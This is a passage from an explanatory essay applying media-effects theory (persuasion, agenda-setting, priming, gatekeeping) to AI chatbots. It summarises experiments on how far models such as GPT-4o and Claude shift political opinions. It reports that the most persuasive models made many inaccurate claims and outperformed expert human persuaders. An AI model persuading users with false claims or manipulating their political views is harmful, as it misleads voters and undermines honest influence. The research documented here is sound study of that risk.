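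On this theory, a chatbot's influence depends less on how many people use it than on what other sources they have. A voter who asks about a county judge whom no local paper has covered depends on the chatbot almost completely, while someone who reads two newspapers and asks it to summarise a tax bill hardly depends on it. People also use chatbots for an unusual range of purposes, from work to medical questions, but the 1976 model isn't enough to determine whether relying on one for spreadsheets makes people more willing to believe it about politics.

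### What one television channel did

*The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, is good evidence that a single outlet can move votes. Fox News, a conservative channel, went on air in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was on cable in about a fifth of American towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. After they adjusted for differences between the towns, whether a town had Fox seemed to be largely a matter of chance. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox was available.

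DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated the national effect at about 200,000 votes and thought it probably decided the election, which came down to 537 votes in Florida. They also estimated the persuasion rate, which is the percentage of people not already convinced who change their view or behaviour after a message reaches them, because of that message. Their estimates range from 3% to 28%, depending on who counts as a viewer. The same total effect implies a higher persuasion rate if fewer people were watching.

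Fox's viewers chose to watch, and many watched regularly for months or years. That repeated exposure may be why DellaVigna and Kaplan found an effect on general-election votes, while Kalla and Broockman, who studied brief campaign contacts, found none. A chatbot could have a similar advantage over a leaflet. Its effect would be harder to detect, though, because a chatbot reaches every town in a country on the day its owner releases it, leaving no towns without it for comparison. Researchers have had to rely on experiments with individual conversations.

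### What a conversation does

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the smallest effects. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against the existing views of about 3,700 Americans, on immigration in one experiment and on politics in the classroom in another. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

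Compared with control groups, these methods moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points in the same survey, except that motivational interviewing had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. This weakens the case that a chatbot's power comes from canalization and supplementation, since the generic message offered neither.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tried to change people's minds about famous politicians, which is a harder task. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support moved towards the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. They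 put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Canadians who talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the equivalent gap for Rafał Trzaskowski over Karol Nawrocki was 9.5 points. These figures compare groups pushed in opposite directions, so they overstate what one campaign would gain. Among Canadians who heard the case for Carney, his support rose by 5 points over the conversation.

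Another 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, and the effects reached double digits. Klapper would have expected opinions on a ballot measure to be easier to change than opinions on Harris and Trump, because most Americans had made up their minds about the two candidates long before.

### Which changes make a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their view, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for reading a 200-word message it had written.

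The team varied the models and their instructions to learn what made them persuasive:

| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
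| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Personalization, the focus of much public worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, made the least difference. By contrast, the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o is slightly bigger than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They could not see what OpenAI had changed, but the models were of equal scale and differed only in their post-training. One update can therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, possibly without the developer intending it.

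People with little money can also make a chatbot more persuasive by choosing among its draft replies. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A model with every advantage tested would move opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. An estimated 30% of the most persuasive model's claims were inaccurate. False claims seem to be a by-product of this style of argument rather than the reason it works, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

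These results may be compatible with those of Argyle and colleagues, who saw no clear benefit from conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. For effects as small as 2.5 to 4 points, that advantage would be only 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues say their experiments could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed a gain of that size. A 0.4-point benefit from tailoring would have been far too small for them to detect. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most, whereas the British ones averaged nine.

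### Chatbots against campaign ads

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 Americans for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their August experiment, the chatbots raised support for lower college tuition for immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with people who saw an unrelated video. A real campaign ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Every model beat the ad, with effects ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

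On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points and the ad had an effect of 5.9, but that comparison is weaker. A technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so Chen, Kalla and Le took the ad's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

The 20.3 points can't be compared directly with the 9 points for GPT-4o in Britain, because Chen, Kalla and Le counted the share of people who supported the policy, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a 100-point scale. If many people are just short of supporting a policy, a small average movement can produce a large increase in the share who support it. The chatbots also had more time than the ad. The median conversation included 614 words from the chatbot, which take two or three minutes to read, so some of the chatbots' advantage over the ad may come from length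 alone.

In November 2025 the team ran another experiment, in which newer models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the most persuasive overall and Grok 4 the least. All four models did better arguing for the more liberal position than for the conservative one. But different people heard the two kinds of argument, so conservatives in this sample may have been easier to persuade on these issues.

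### Newer models against trained humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with people who persuade competitively or professionally. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, using models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

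| Persuader | Movement of opinion, in points | Chatbots' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the chatbots' average.

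The chatbots normally sent almost 300 words within a second. When the team made them write like the debaters, with about 50 words per message and a delay of a minute and a half, their lead over the debaters disappeared. Champion debaters may do better when they can speak instead of type, and canvassers can usually be seen and heard. In typed conversation, though, the chatbots' usual lead is strong evidence against the old finding that personal contact persuades better than any mass medium.

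The advantage extended to fundraising. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude by 21.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could get British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Signing meant going to another website and entering a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

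The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, and changed opinions mainly among those who did not. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where chatbots mostly changed the preferences of a candidate's opponents and made the candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote. Canalization describes the petition results well, because the conversation turned an existing attitude into an act, but it does not explain the shift among opponents, which is larger than Lazarsfeld and Merton's work would suggest.

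xAI's Grok 4.5 was the newest model in any of these experiments. It persuaded people too, although a short warning beforehand cut the effect by roughly half across the two studies that Orchinik and Rand (2026) report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

### Whether the facts do the persuading

Researchers disagree about why these conversations work, and the answer affects how a developer could make a chatbot less persuasive. If facts persuade, an informative chatbot will change opinions whether or not anyone wants it to, and the only way to reduce the effect is to have it give people less information. If encouragement or flattery persuades, a developer could train that out without making the chatbot less informative.

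The evidence that facts persuade comes mainly from two teams led by Hackenburg that studied opinion change. In the 2025 experiments, chatbots told to use facts and evidence persuaded more than those told to use any of seven other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with debaters, slowing the chatbots down cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After coaching, debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation and gained at most a point, which is about what the 2025 figure of 0.3 points per claim would predict.

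Lin and colleagues tested the same idea by telling some chatbots to avoid facts. In Canada, this reduced the gain in votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no significant difference to votes for Carney or to voting intentions in Poland's first round.

Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction as the 2025 British experiments and found no overall benefit. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had a model rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations. Suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest relation to how much the conversations persuaded people, while citing sources, evidence and numbers had none.

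That last result is weak evidence. As Chen, Kalla and Le acknowledge, a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because it has already persuaded the user. GPT-5's losses in persuasiveness are stronger evidence, because the team assigned the instructions at random. They show that an instruction to use facts can make a good persuader worse, perhaps because it then does less of the other things it does well.

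These experiments do not show that information is useless. Chen, Kalla and Le rated how prominent the evidence was but did not count claims, and a model that writes 757 words in a typical conversation will probably make plenty of claims whatever its instructions. None of the experiments changed the number of claims while keeping length, tone and speed the same. Until one does, the most likely reading is that a large supply of relevant claims helps a chatbot change opinions, and that telling a model to concentrate on facts helps only sometimes.

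The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the contest with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

Facts appear to matter much less for actions than for opinions. The information instruction was among the best ways to change opinions about the petitions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a combination of all the strategies. Across strategies and models, larger effects on opinions did not predict larger effects on signing.

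### How long the effect lasts

Four teams went back to their participants later:

| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 13 points | 5 points after five weeks |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o, 2025 | About 9 points | 36% to 42% after a month |
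| Hackenburg and colleagues, several models, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The first three results are similar, considering how different the subjects and models were. A little over a third of the effect remained after a month. After five months, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, whereas fading at a constant rate would have left about 0.1. This suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the effect lasts much longer. The 1.9-point estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, but it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since people had little reason to keep that up for months.

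However, the effects of conversation do not seem to last longer than those of other messages. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the video's effect faded just as fast as the chatbot's. The human persuaders' effect in the debater experiments faded more, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither humans nor Claude showed a lasting effect on donations when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

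An effect of 2 points after six months would be large for an outlet with hundreds of millions of users, though it is small for a campaign that has to pay for every conversation. Fox News had a large effect overall by shifting towns less than a point each.

### Forced exposure, one conversation at a time

The main objection to this evidence is that the researchers paid people to take part. A referee for *Nature* raised it in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), by Lin and colleagues, noting that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than most voters are. Outside a survey, people are distracted, cynical or busy. Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns surround people with competing messages, so the experiments also gave the chatbot a monopoly that Lazarsfeld and Merton thought rare. The best evidence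 for limited effects is how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot.

Two details partly answer the objection. In the 2025 British experiments, people could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Many were apparently content to keep discussing politics with a chatbot once they had started. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and people who know that are usually harder to persuade. Neither detail shows that voters would start such a conversation on their own.

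The stronger reply, which comes from Noelle-Neumann, is about repetition. Forced exposure makes the experiments overstate a chatbot's influence, but testing a single conversation could make them understate it, because daily use supplies repetition that an ad can't match. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 13 points, 38% of the effect survives each month, and the person has a similar conversation every month. If the effects add up, the total approaches 13 ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 21 points, just after each conversation and about 8 points just before the next. Under these assumptions, repetition does more to keep opinion from drifting back than to push it further.

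The effects of repeated conversations might not simply add up. A second conversation has fewer new facts to offer, and people who have already changed their views have less room to move further. The months of political ads that Aggarwal and colleagues tested also had disappointing results. But another conversation can introduce new claims and answer new doubts, which another showing of the same ad cannot. Argyle and colleagues and the 2026 debater team both name repeated exposure as a question for future research.

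The reply also depends on people returning to the same political subject. At the rate recorded among Claude's American users, someone who has one conversation a day will discuss politics about once every 200 days, and most of the effect of one discussion will have faded by the next. Regular repetition happens among the weekly political users in Verasight's survey. Within that group, Ball-Rokeach and DeFleur would expect the largest effects among people with few other sources of information.

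## The case that chatbots shape which issues people think about

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the subject, such as tuition for immigrants. Agenda-setting research examines an earlier step: why people are thinking about tuition at all rather than crime or rent. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. If he was right, a medium can affect politics without changing anyone's opinion, and the limited-effects findings do little to rule that out.

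### What McCombs and Shaw measured in Chapel Hill

During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill which problems the government should concentrate on, and counted how often they named each issue. They also measured how prominent each issue was in the campaign coverage of the newspapers, news magazines and network broadcasts available in the town. The main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between the media's emphasis and the voters' was +0.97, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

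This number measures how closely the news's ranking of issues matched the voters' ranking. McCombs and Shaw pooled the voters' answers, so the two rankings could match even if hardly any individual voter ranked the issues as the news did.

McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, counts more than 300 later studies and reports a correlation of +0.50 or better between media and public priorities in the vast majority of comparisons. Most researchers measure the public's priorities with a question the Gallup poll has asked for decades about the most important problem facing the country.

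### A rank correlation for a chatbot

The same calculation works for a chatbot. Suppose researchers ask one a thousand times, in varied wording, what matters in the coming election, and measure how much of its answers is about each of five issues. In the same month, pollsters ask people which of the five is most important. The figures here are invented.

| Issue | Share of chatbot's answers | Chatbot's rank | Share of public | Public's rank | Difference in rank, squared |
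|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 32% | 1 | 36% | 1 | 0 |
| Health care | 25% | 2 | 17% | 3 | 1 |
| Climate | 19% | 3 | 8% | 5 | 4 |
| Immigration | 15% | 4 | 27% | 2 | 4 |
| Inheritance tax | 9% | 5 | 12% | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, uses the sum of the last column, which is 10, and the number of issues, *n*:

**correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 60 ÷ 120 = 0.5**

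That correlation just reaches the level McCombs describes as usual, but with only five issues it is weak evidence. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, and 27 of those would give a correlation of 0.5 or more with the chatbot's ranking, so two unrelated lists would match this closely more than a fifth of the time. Only five of the 120 rankings reach 0.9, so a result like Chapel Hill's is much less likely to occur by chance.

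The calculation also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between issues. Immigration could fall from 15% of the chatbot's answers to 10% without changing the correlation. The correlation doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced the public or the public influenced the chatbot, since the news may have influenced both.

### Altered newscasts and randomly timed stories

The direction of influence is also unclear with newspapers, because editors may cover crime when readers are already worried about it. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) avoided this problem by altering the news. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to take part over six days. On four of those days, participants watched what they believed was the previous evening's network newscast, but the researchers had removed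 some stories and inserted real ones from an archive.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems at the start and second a day after the last broadcast, while its rank in the other group barely changed. In a second experiment, with 44 people, defence rose from sixth to fourth in one group and pollution rose from fifth to second in another. Stories about inflation had no such effect, probably because participants already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20.

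The more objections viewers listed to the news stories, the less their priorities changed, and the viewers who knew most about politics objected most. Remembering more of the stories did not make viewers more likely to change their priorities.

These groups were very small, and the participants were in a converted office rather than at home. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran a much larger test with real outlets, published in 2017 as *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American news organisations, which agreed to publish articles on approved subjects at times the researchers set at random. A few outlets at a time wrote about the same broad policy area, and the researchers compared the week of publication with a week when those articles did not run.

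The articles led to about 13,000 additional Twitter posts in the policy area over the week, equal to 63% of a normal day's discussion, or about 9% more than usual across the week. Posting about an issue is not quite the same as thinking it important, but because the articles' timing was random, editors following their readers' interests can't explain the extra posts.

### Priming

Iyengar and colleagues also tested for priming, in which people come to judge their leaders by the issues that the news makes prominent. Suppose a voter gives the president 8 out of 10 for defence and 3 out of 10 for the economy. If the economy makes up 70% of her overall judgement and defence 30%, the president scores 4.5. If a month of news about defence reverses those weights, he scores 6.5, though she has not changed her mind about his record on either issue.

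In the second experiment, the correlation between viewers' ratings of Jimmy Carter on defence and their ratings of his overall performance was 0.88 among those who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. Pollution and inflation showed smaller differences in the same direction, even though the inflation stories had not made inflation seem any more important. The first experiment's results were less consistent, as ratings of Carter's competence went against the prediction. With so few viewers, no single correlation is very precise. In later experiments, which McCombs describes, Iyengar and Kinder found priming on more issues. The effect was larger when stories emphasised the president's responsibility for the problem.

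Priming has limits. McCombs gives the example of Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Despite months of coverage, most Americans refused to treat it as a test of how well Clinton governed.

A chatbot can prime people whenever they ask for a judgement without giving criteria. Answering "Has this government done a good job?" requires criteria, and most users will probably leave the choice to the model. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT, instead supplied his own after ChatGPT prompted him for them.

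### Attributes and the need for orientation

The second level of agenda-setting concerns attributes, the features of an issue or person that coverage emphasises. The attributes of an inheritance tax include the revenue it raises, its effect on farms and the paperwork. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) notes that this work is close to research on framing, which studies how the presentation of an issue affects people's understanding of it.

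Researchers measure the second level as they do the first, but with lists of attributes instead of issues. In 1976, they compared how New York Democrats described the contenders for their party's nomination with how *Newsweek* had described them in January. The correlation was +0.64 in mid-February and +0.83 by late March. In Taipei, voters' descriptions of three candidates for mayor matched those in newspapers but not those on television. McCombs thinks this was because voters knew that the government and the ruling party controlled the television stations. If he is right, a chatbot that users believed to be under political control would have less influence of this kind.

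McCombs considers influence over attributes the greater power because it affects how a debate comes out. In the earlier example, the users had all brought up the tax themselves. The chatbot's tilt was in the attributes of the tax, because it mentioned farm sales more often than revenue.

McCombs's explanation of who is most open to agenda-setting is also relevant to chatbots. He uses the term "need for orientation" for the discomfort people feel when a subject matters to them and they don't understand it. In one set of results, the correlation between television's issue agenda and the public's was 0.05 among people with a low need for orientation, 0.41 among people with a moderate need and 0.55 among people with a high need. For newspapers, the correlations were 0.29, 0.59 and 0.68.

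Someone who asks a chatbot what an inheritance tax would mean for her has shown that she cares about the subject and is unsure about it, so under McCombs's theory she belongs to the most receptive group. But she was already thinking about the tax when she asked, so the answer can do little to make her think about it. The theory therefore predicts that chatbots will usually have little influence over which issues their users think about and more over what users associate with those issues. The New Haven results also support this prediction, since the people who resisted there were those who knew enough to object.

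### When the user picks the topic

Newspaper editors show which issues they consider important through their choice of lead story, the size of the headline and the page a story appears on. McCombs attributes agenda-setting to such cues, repeated day after day. Chatbot users don't see a front page, so someone who asks about her mother's flat gets an answer about the flat and no sign that far more users asked about immigration that day.

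Most political requests are also narrow. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections, and classed 3.9% of them as political. That is roughly eight times the share in the Claude data, probably in part because Zu counts any dealing with public institutions, such as a complaint to an agency. These users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical. Most of their political requests were practical. They wanted information, a draft or help with a document much more often than they wanted to give an opinion, and such requests give a chatbot little reason to list the nation's problems.

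If everyone asks chatbots different questions, the public may come to share fewer concerns. Resendez and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, looked for signs of this among users of voice assistants, an older kind of conversational program. For seven days in October 2021, they asked 352 people in the Netherlands to list the five most important issues in the country and in the news. The participants got news mainly from Google Assistant, Facebook or the website of NOS, the public broadcaster. The researchers then checked how often each person's issues appeared among the day's five most common.

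The researchers had expected NOS readers to agree most and Facebook users least. Instead, the Google Assistant users agreed least, and the other two groups did not differ reliably. This gives only slight support to the idea that conversational programs weaken a common agenda. People had chosen their own sources, so those who relied on a voice assistant may already have had unusual concerns, and they may also have followed other news. Voice assistants in 2021 also mostly passed on items from news outlets and could not discuss them as current chatbots can.

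### Where users get their topics

People get many of their questions from the news. Medienanstalt NRW's *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study for the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, had 2,009 chatbot users type their own questions into a chatbot during a survey in March and April 2026. In the first task, they could ask about any political subject. War with Iran had broken out a few weeks earlier, and it strongly influenced what they asked. In this task, 54% of opening prompts referred to a particular event, and 77% sought current information. In the second task, the survey supplied the topic, and only 9% of opening prompts referred to an event.

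Participants could choose any topic, and many chose the one leading the news. In such cases, traditional media set the agenda before the conversation begins, and the chatbot gives people more exposure to a subject they have already encountered.

Zu found that the American presidential election of 2024 similarly changed what people said to chatbots. After the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner, American users did not discuss politics with chatbots much more often, but those who discussed it expressed more opinions, in more emotional and extreme terms. Conversations outside the United States showed no comparable change.

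Some users do ask chatbots which topics are in the news or matter most. The prompts that Medienanstalt NRW quotes include a question about what was on the *Tagesschau*, Germany's main evening news programme, where the broadcaster has already chosen the topics. They also include a request for the day's most important political topics, which leaves the choice to the model, as would a voter's question about what matters in this election. The study gives no count of such open requests, and a chatbot's power over which issues people think about depends heavily on how common they are.

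The news also influences many of the answers. In the first task of the German study, 67% of opening prompts triggered a web search, as did 95% of those containing a word such as "current" or "latest". NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes an American study in which chatbots mostly cited news coverage. According to that study, models reproduce a party's case more coherently when the party has made it consistently in its campaign material, official records and media coverage. They gave a coherent version of the Republicans' economic message, about producing more energy and cutting the cost of government, but scattered versions of the Democrats'. A party with a disciplined message may therefore have some influence on a chatbot's attribute agenda without dealing with the company that runs it.

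In the German study, most questions about opinions or background did not trigger a search, so the model answered from its training alone. Older text and the developer's post-training choices determine what such an answer emphasises, and recent news has no effect on it. The study used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and current chatbots may search more often.

### How far a user's wording changes the agenda

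Even a user who asks about a specific topic doesn't control everything in the answer. Search engines gave an early indication of this. In *Algorithmic Agenda Setting*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2022) used a program to search Google every hour for "Joe Biden" and "Donald Trump" during the last two months of the 2020 campaign, then compared the topics of the results with those of about 27,000 news articles. The rank correlation was 0.71 for each candidate, so Google put topics in roughly the same order as the news media, though the amount of attention each topic received often differed considerably between the two.

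They then added one of 22 topics to each name, as a voter with a particular interest might. This raised the added topic's share of the results by an average of 11 percentage points for Biden and 14 for Trump. Immigration didn't appear in the results for either name alone, but made up 6 or 7% when it was added to the search. Adding the environment to Biden's name raised that topic's share only from 8.1% to 9.9%. The order of topics still significantly resembled the original order in 7 of the 22 searches for Biden and 11 of those for Trump. Most additions also brought in more material about the economy, even when the added topic had no obvious connection to it. Trielli and Diakopoulos conclude that users have real but limited power over the agenda they see.

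In a similar study of Norway's 2025 election campaign, Stefan Geiß (2026), of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared how much emphasis chatbots, search engines and news websites gave to issues, candidates and parties. When he asked the chatbots conventional questions, their emphasis on issues and candidates was very similar to that of search engines and news websites. The main difference was that chatbots paid roughly equal attention to all the major parties, while the news media concentrated on the large ones. Smaller parties would benefit from that if many voters asked chatbots such questions.

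When the prompts included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted their emphasis significantly towards issues and parties that fitted the description. Geiß warns that a user and a chatbot could together start a spiral of partisan selectivity, in which each answer leads the user further towards one side. The news media would then lose their influence over which issues that user thinks about.

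A small survey of voters suggested that this was not yet happening on any scale. Geiß inferred that chatbots had little impact because few voters used them for the election, and most of those who did asked conventional questions, which would have led to much the same emphasis as the news. Unlike Iyengar and colleagues, who studied viewers, he did not measure whether chatbot users came to care about different issues.

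The German study supports Geiß's point about conventional questions. About 59% of opening prompts in the free-choice task were a single complete question, and another 27% were just keywords, such as "Iran war". Users told the chatbot to take on a role in only 0.4% of prompts and wrote several sentences in fewer than 7%. Medienanstalt NRW did not count personal details, but prompts this short have little room for them.

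Users may not need to mention their occupation to get an answer tailored to it. The chatbot in the survey had no information about the person typing, whereas commercial chatbots can draw on earlier conversations and stored preferences, as the German study notes. If a chatbot already has a record that its user is a farmer, a three-word question about the election might get the answer that Geiß got only by mentioning an occupation. Neither study tested this. If this happens widely, the Norwegian finding that looks most reassuring, that ordinary questions lead to the ordinary news agenda, may not hold for people who have used the same chatbot for years.

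### Treating the person and the chatbot as one unit

Agenda-setting theory assumed that it was clear who set the agenda. In May 2026 Spiro Kiousis, Josh Anderson and two colleagues argued in *The agenda game* that AI calls this assumption into question. They propose treating a human communicator and an AI system as a combined entity that affects the prominence of topics, their attributes and the links between them. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals* (2026), the paper is conceptual and focuses on people who use AI to achieve communication goals, such as a campaign's press office.

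The idea also applies to ordinary users. A farmer who mentions his farm when asking about the election may get an answer that begins with the inheritance tax, while a nurse may get one that begins with hospital waiting times. Both the user's message and the model shape that emphasis. Researchers who send a chatbot the same neutral question a thousand times will record an agenda that the farmer and the nurse never see. In the worked example, the chatbot's average ranking of issues could match the public's perfectly even if every user had received a different list.

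Treating the user and the developer as one unit, as the proposal does, could hide how much each contributes, but researchers can still separate them. Geiß varied the prompts and saw how much the user's half mattered, and sending the same prompts to several models would show how much the developer's half matters. If the old version of a model brought up immigration in one out of six election answers, and the new version did so in one out of three with the same prompts, the users could not have caused the difference.

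## The case that chatbots decide which information gets through

A forced farm sale or a revenue estimate can influence a chatbot's users only if the chatbot includes it in an answer. Gatekeeping research studies who makes that selection, at what stage and under what pressures. The theory assumes less about the audience than theories of persuasion do, because a fact can be left out regardless of what readers believe. It also focuses on the developer's part in shaping an answer, since users can reword a question but can't see what the system left out.

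### From the kitchen to the wire desk

The idea comes from the Second World War, when the psychologist Kurt Lewin belonged to a group that studied how to change what Americans ate under rationing, for example by getting them to accept liver and kidney. According to Transatlantic Perspectives' *Kurt Lewin*, the group treated women as household "gatekeepers". Food reached the table through channels such as the shop and the garden, and the gatekeeper decided what got through, usually with the family's tastes in mind. Shortly before his death in 1947, Lewin pointed out that news also travels through channels and gates.

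David Manning White applied the idea of gatekeeping to a newspaper in *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964). He examined the agency stories that reached the wire editor of a Midwestern paper, whom he called Mr. Gates, during a week in February 1949, and the editor's reasons for rejecting most of them. Mr. Gates used about a tenth of the copy. He made two-thirds of the rejections for lack of space and the other third because he judged the stories unsuitable. White called the decisions "highly subjective".

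But Mr. Gates could choose only from what the agencies sent him. Gold and Simmons studied 24 Iowa dailies that got all their state, national and international news from a single Associated Press circuit. They ranked types of news by how much the agency supplied and by how much the papers printed, and the agreement between the two rankings was 0.915, where 1 is perfect. The editors threw stories away but still passed on roughly the agency's mix. *På återbesök hos Mr Gates* (1967), a Swedish summary of a later version of White's study, lists the gates in order as the correspondent, the agency and the newsroom.

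Other researchers looked at the pressures on the editor. Reese and Ballinger (2001), in *The roots of a sociology of news*, contrast White's interest in one man's reasons with Warren Breed's 1955 study of how newsrooms teach reporters to follow policy. By Dimmick's *The Gate Keeper* (1974), researchers were studying the organisations editors worked in as well as their individual biases. Pamela Shoemaker and Tim Vos later sorted the influences into five levels in *Gatekeeping Theory* (2009). Hsu (2010), in *Factors affecting tv editing and responsive strategy*, used an earlier version of the scheme to survey 127 editors at 24-hour news channels. Younger and more junior editors were more likely to follow their own taste, and time was the main pressure from routine.

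Applied to a chatbot, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Newspaper | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The editor's taste | The people who write the model's rules and rate sample answers |
| Routines | Deadlines and page space | Answer length and the conditions for a web search |
| Organisation | Newsroom policy | The developer's policies and standing instructions |
| Social institutions | News agencies, advertisers, governments | Publishers, search companies, governments |
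| Social system | Beliefs that most of the society shares | The languages and cultures behind the training text |

The individual level changes most, because there is no editor like Mr. Gates whom a researcher can ask why an answer left out the revenue. Governments still apply pressure. China requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values" (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*). In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the US government would contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral".

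### One question, six gates

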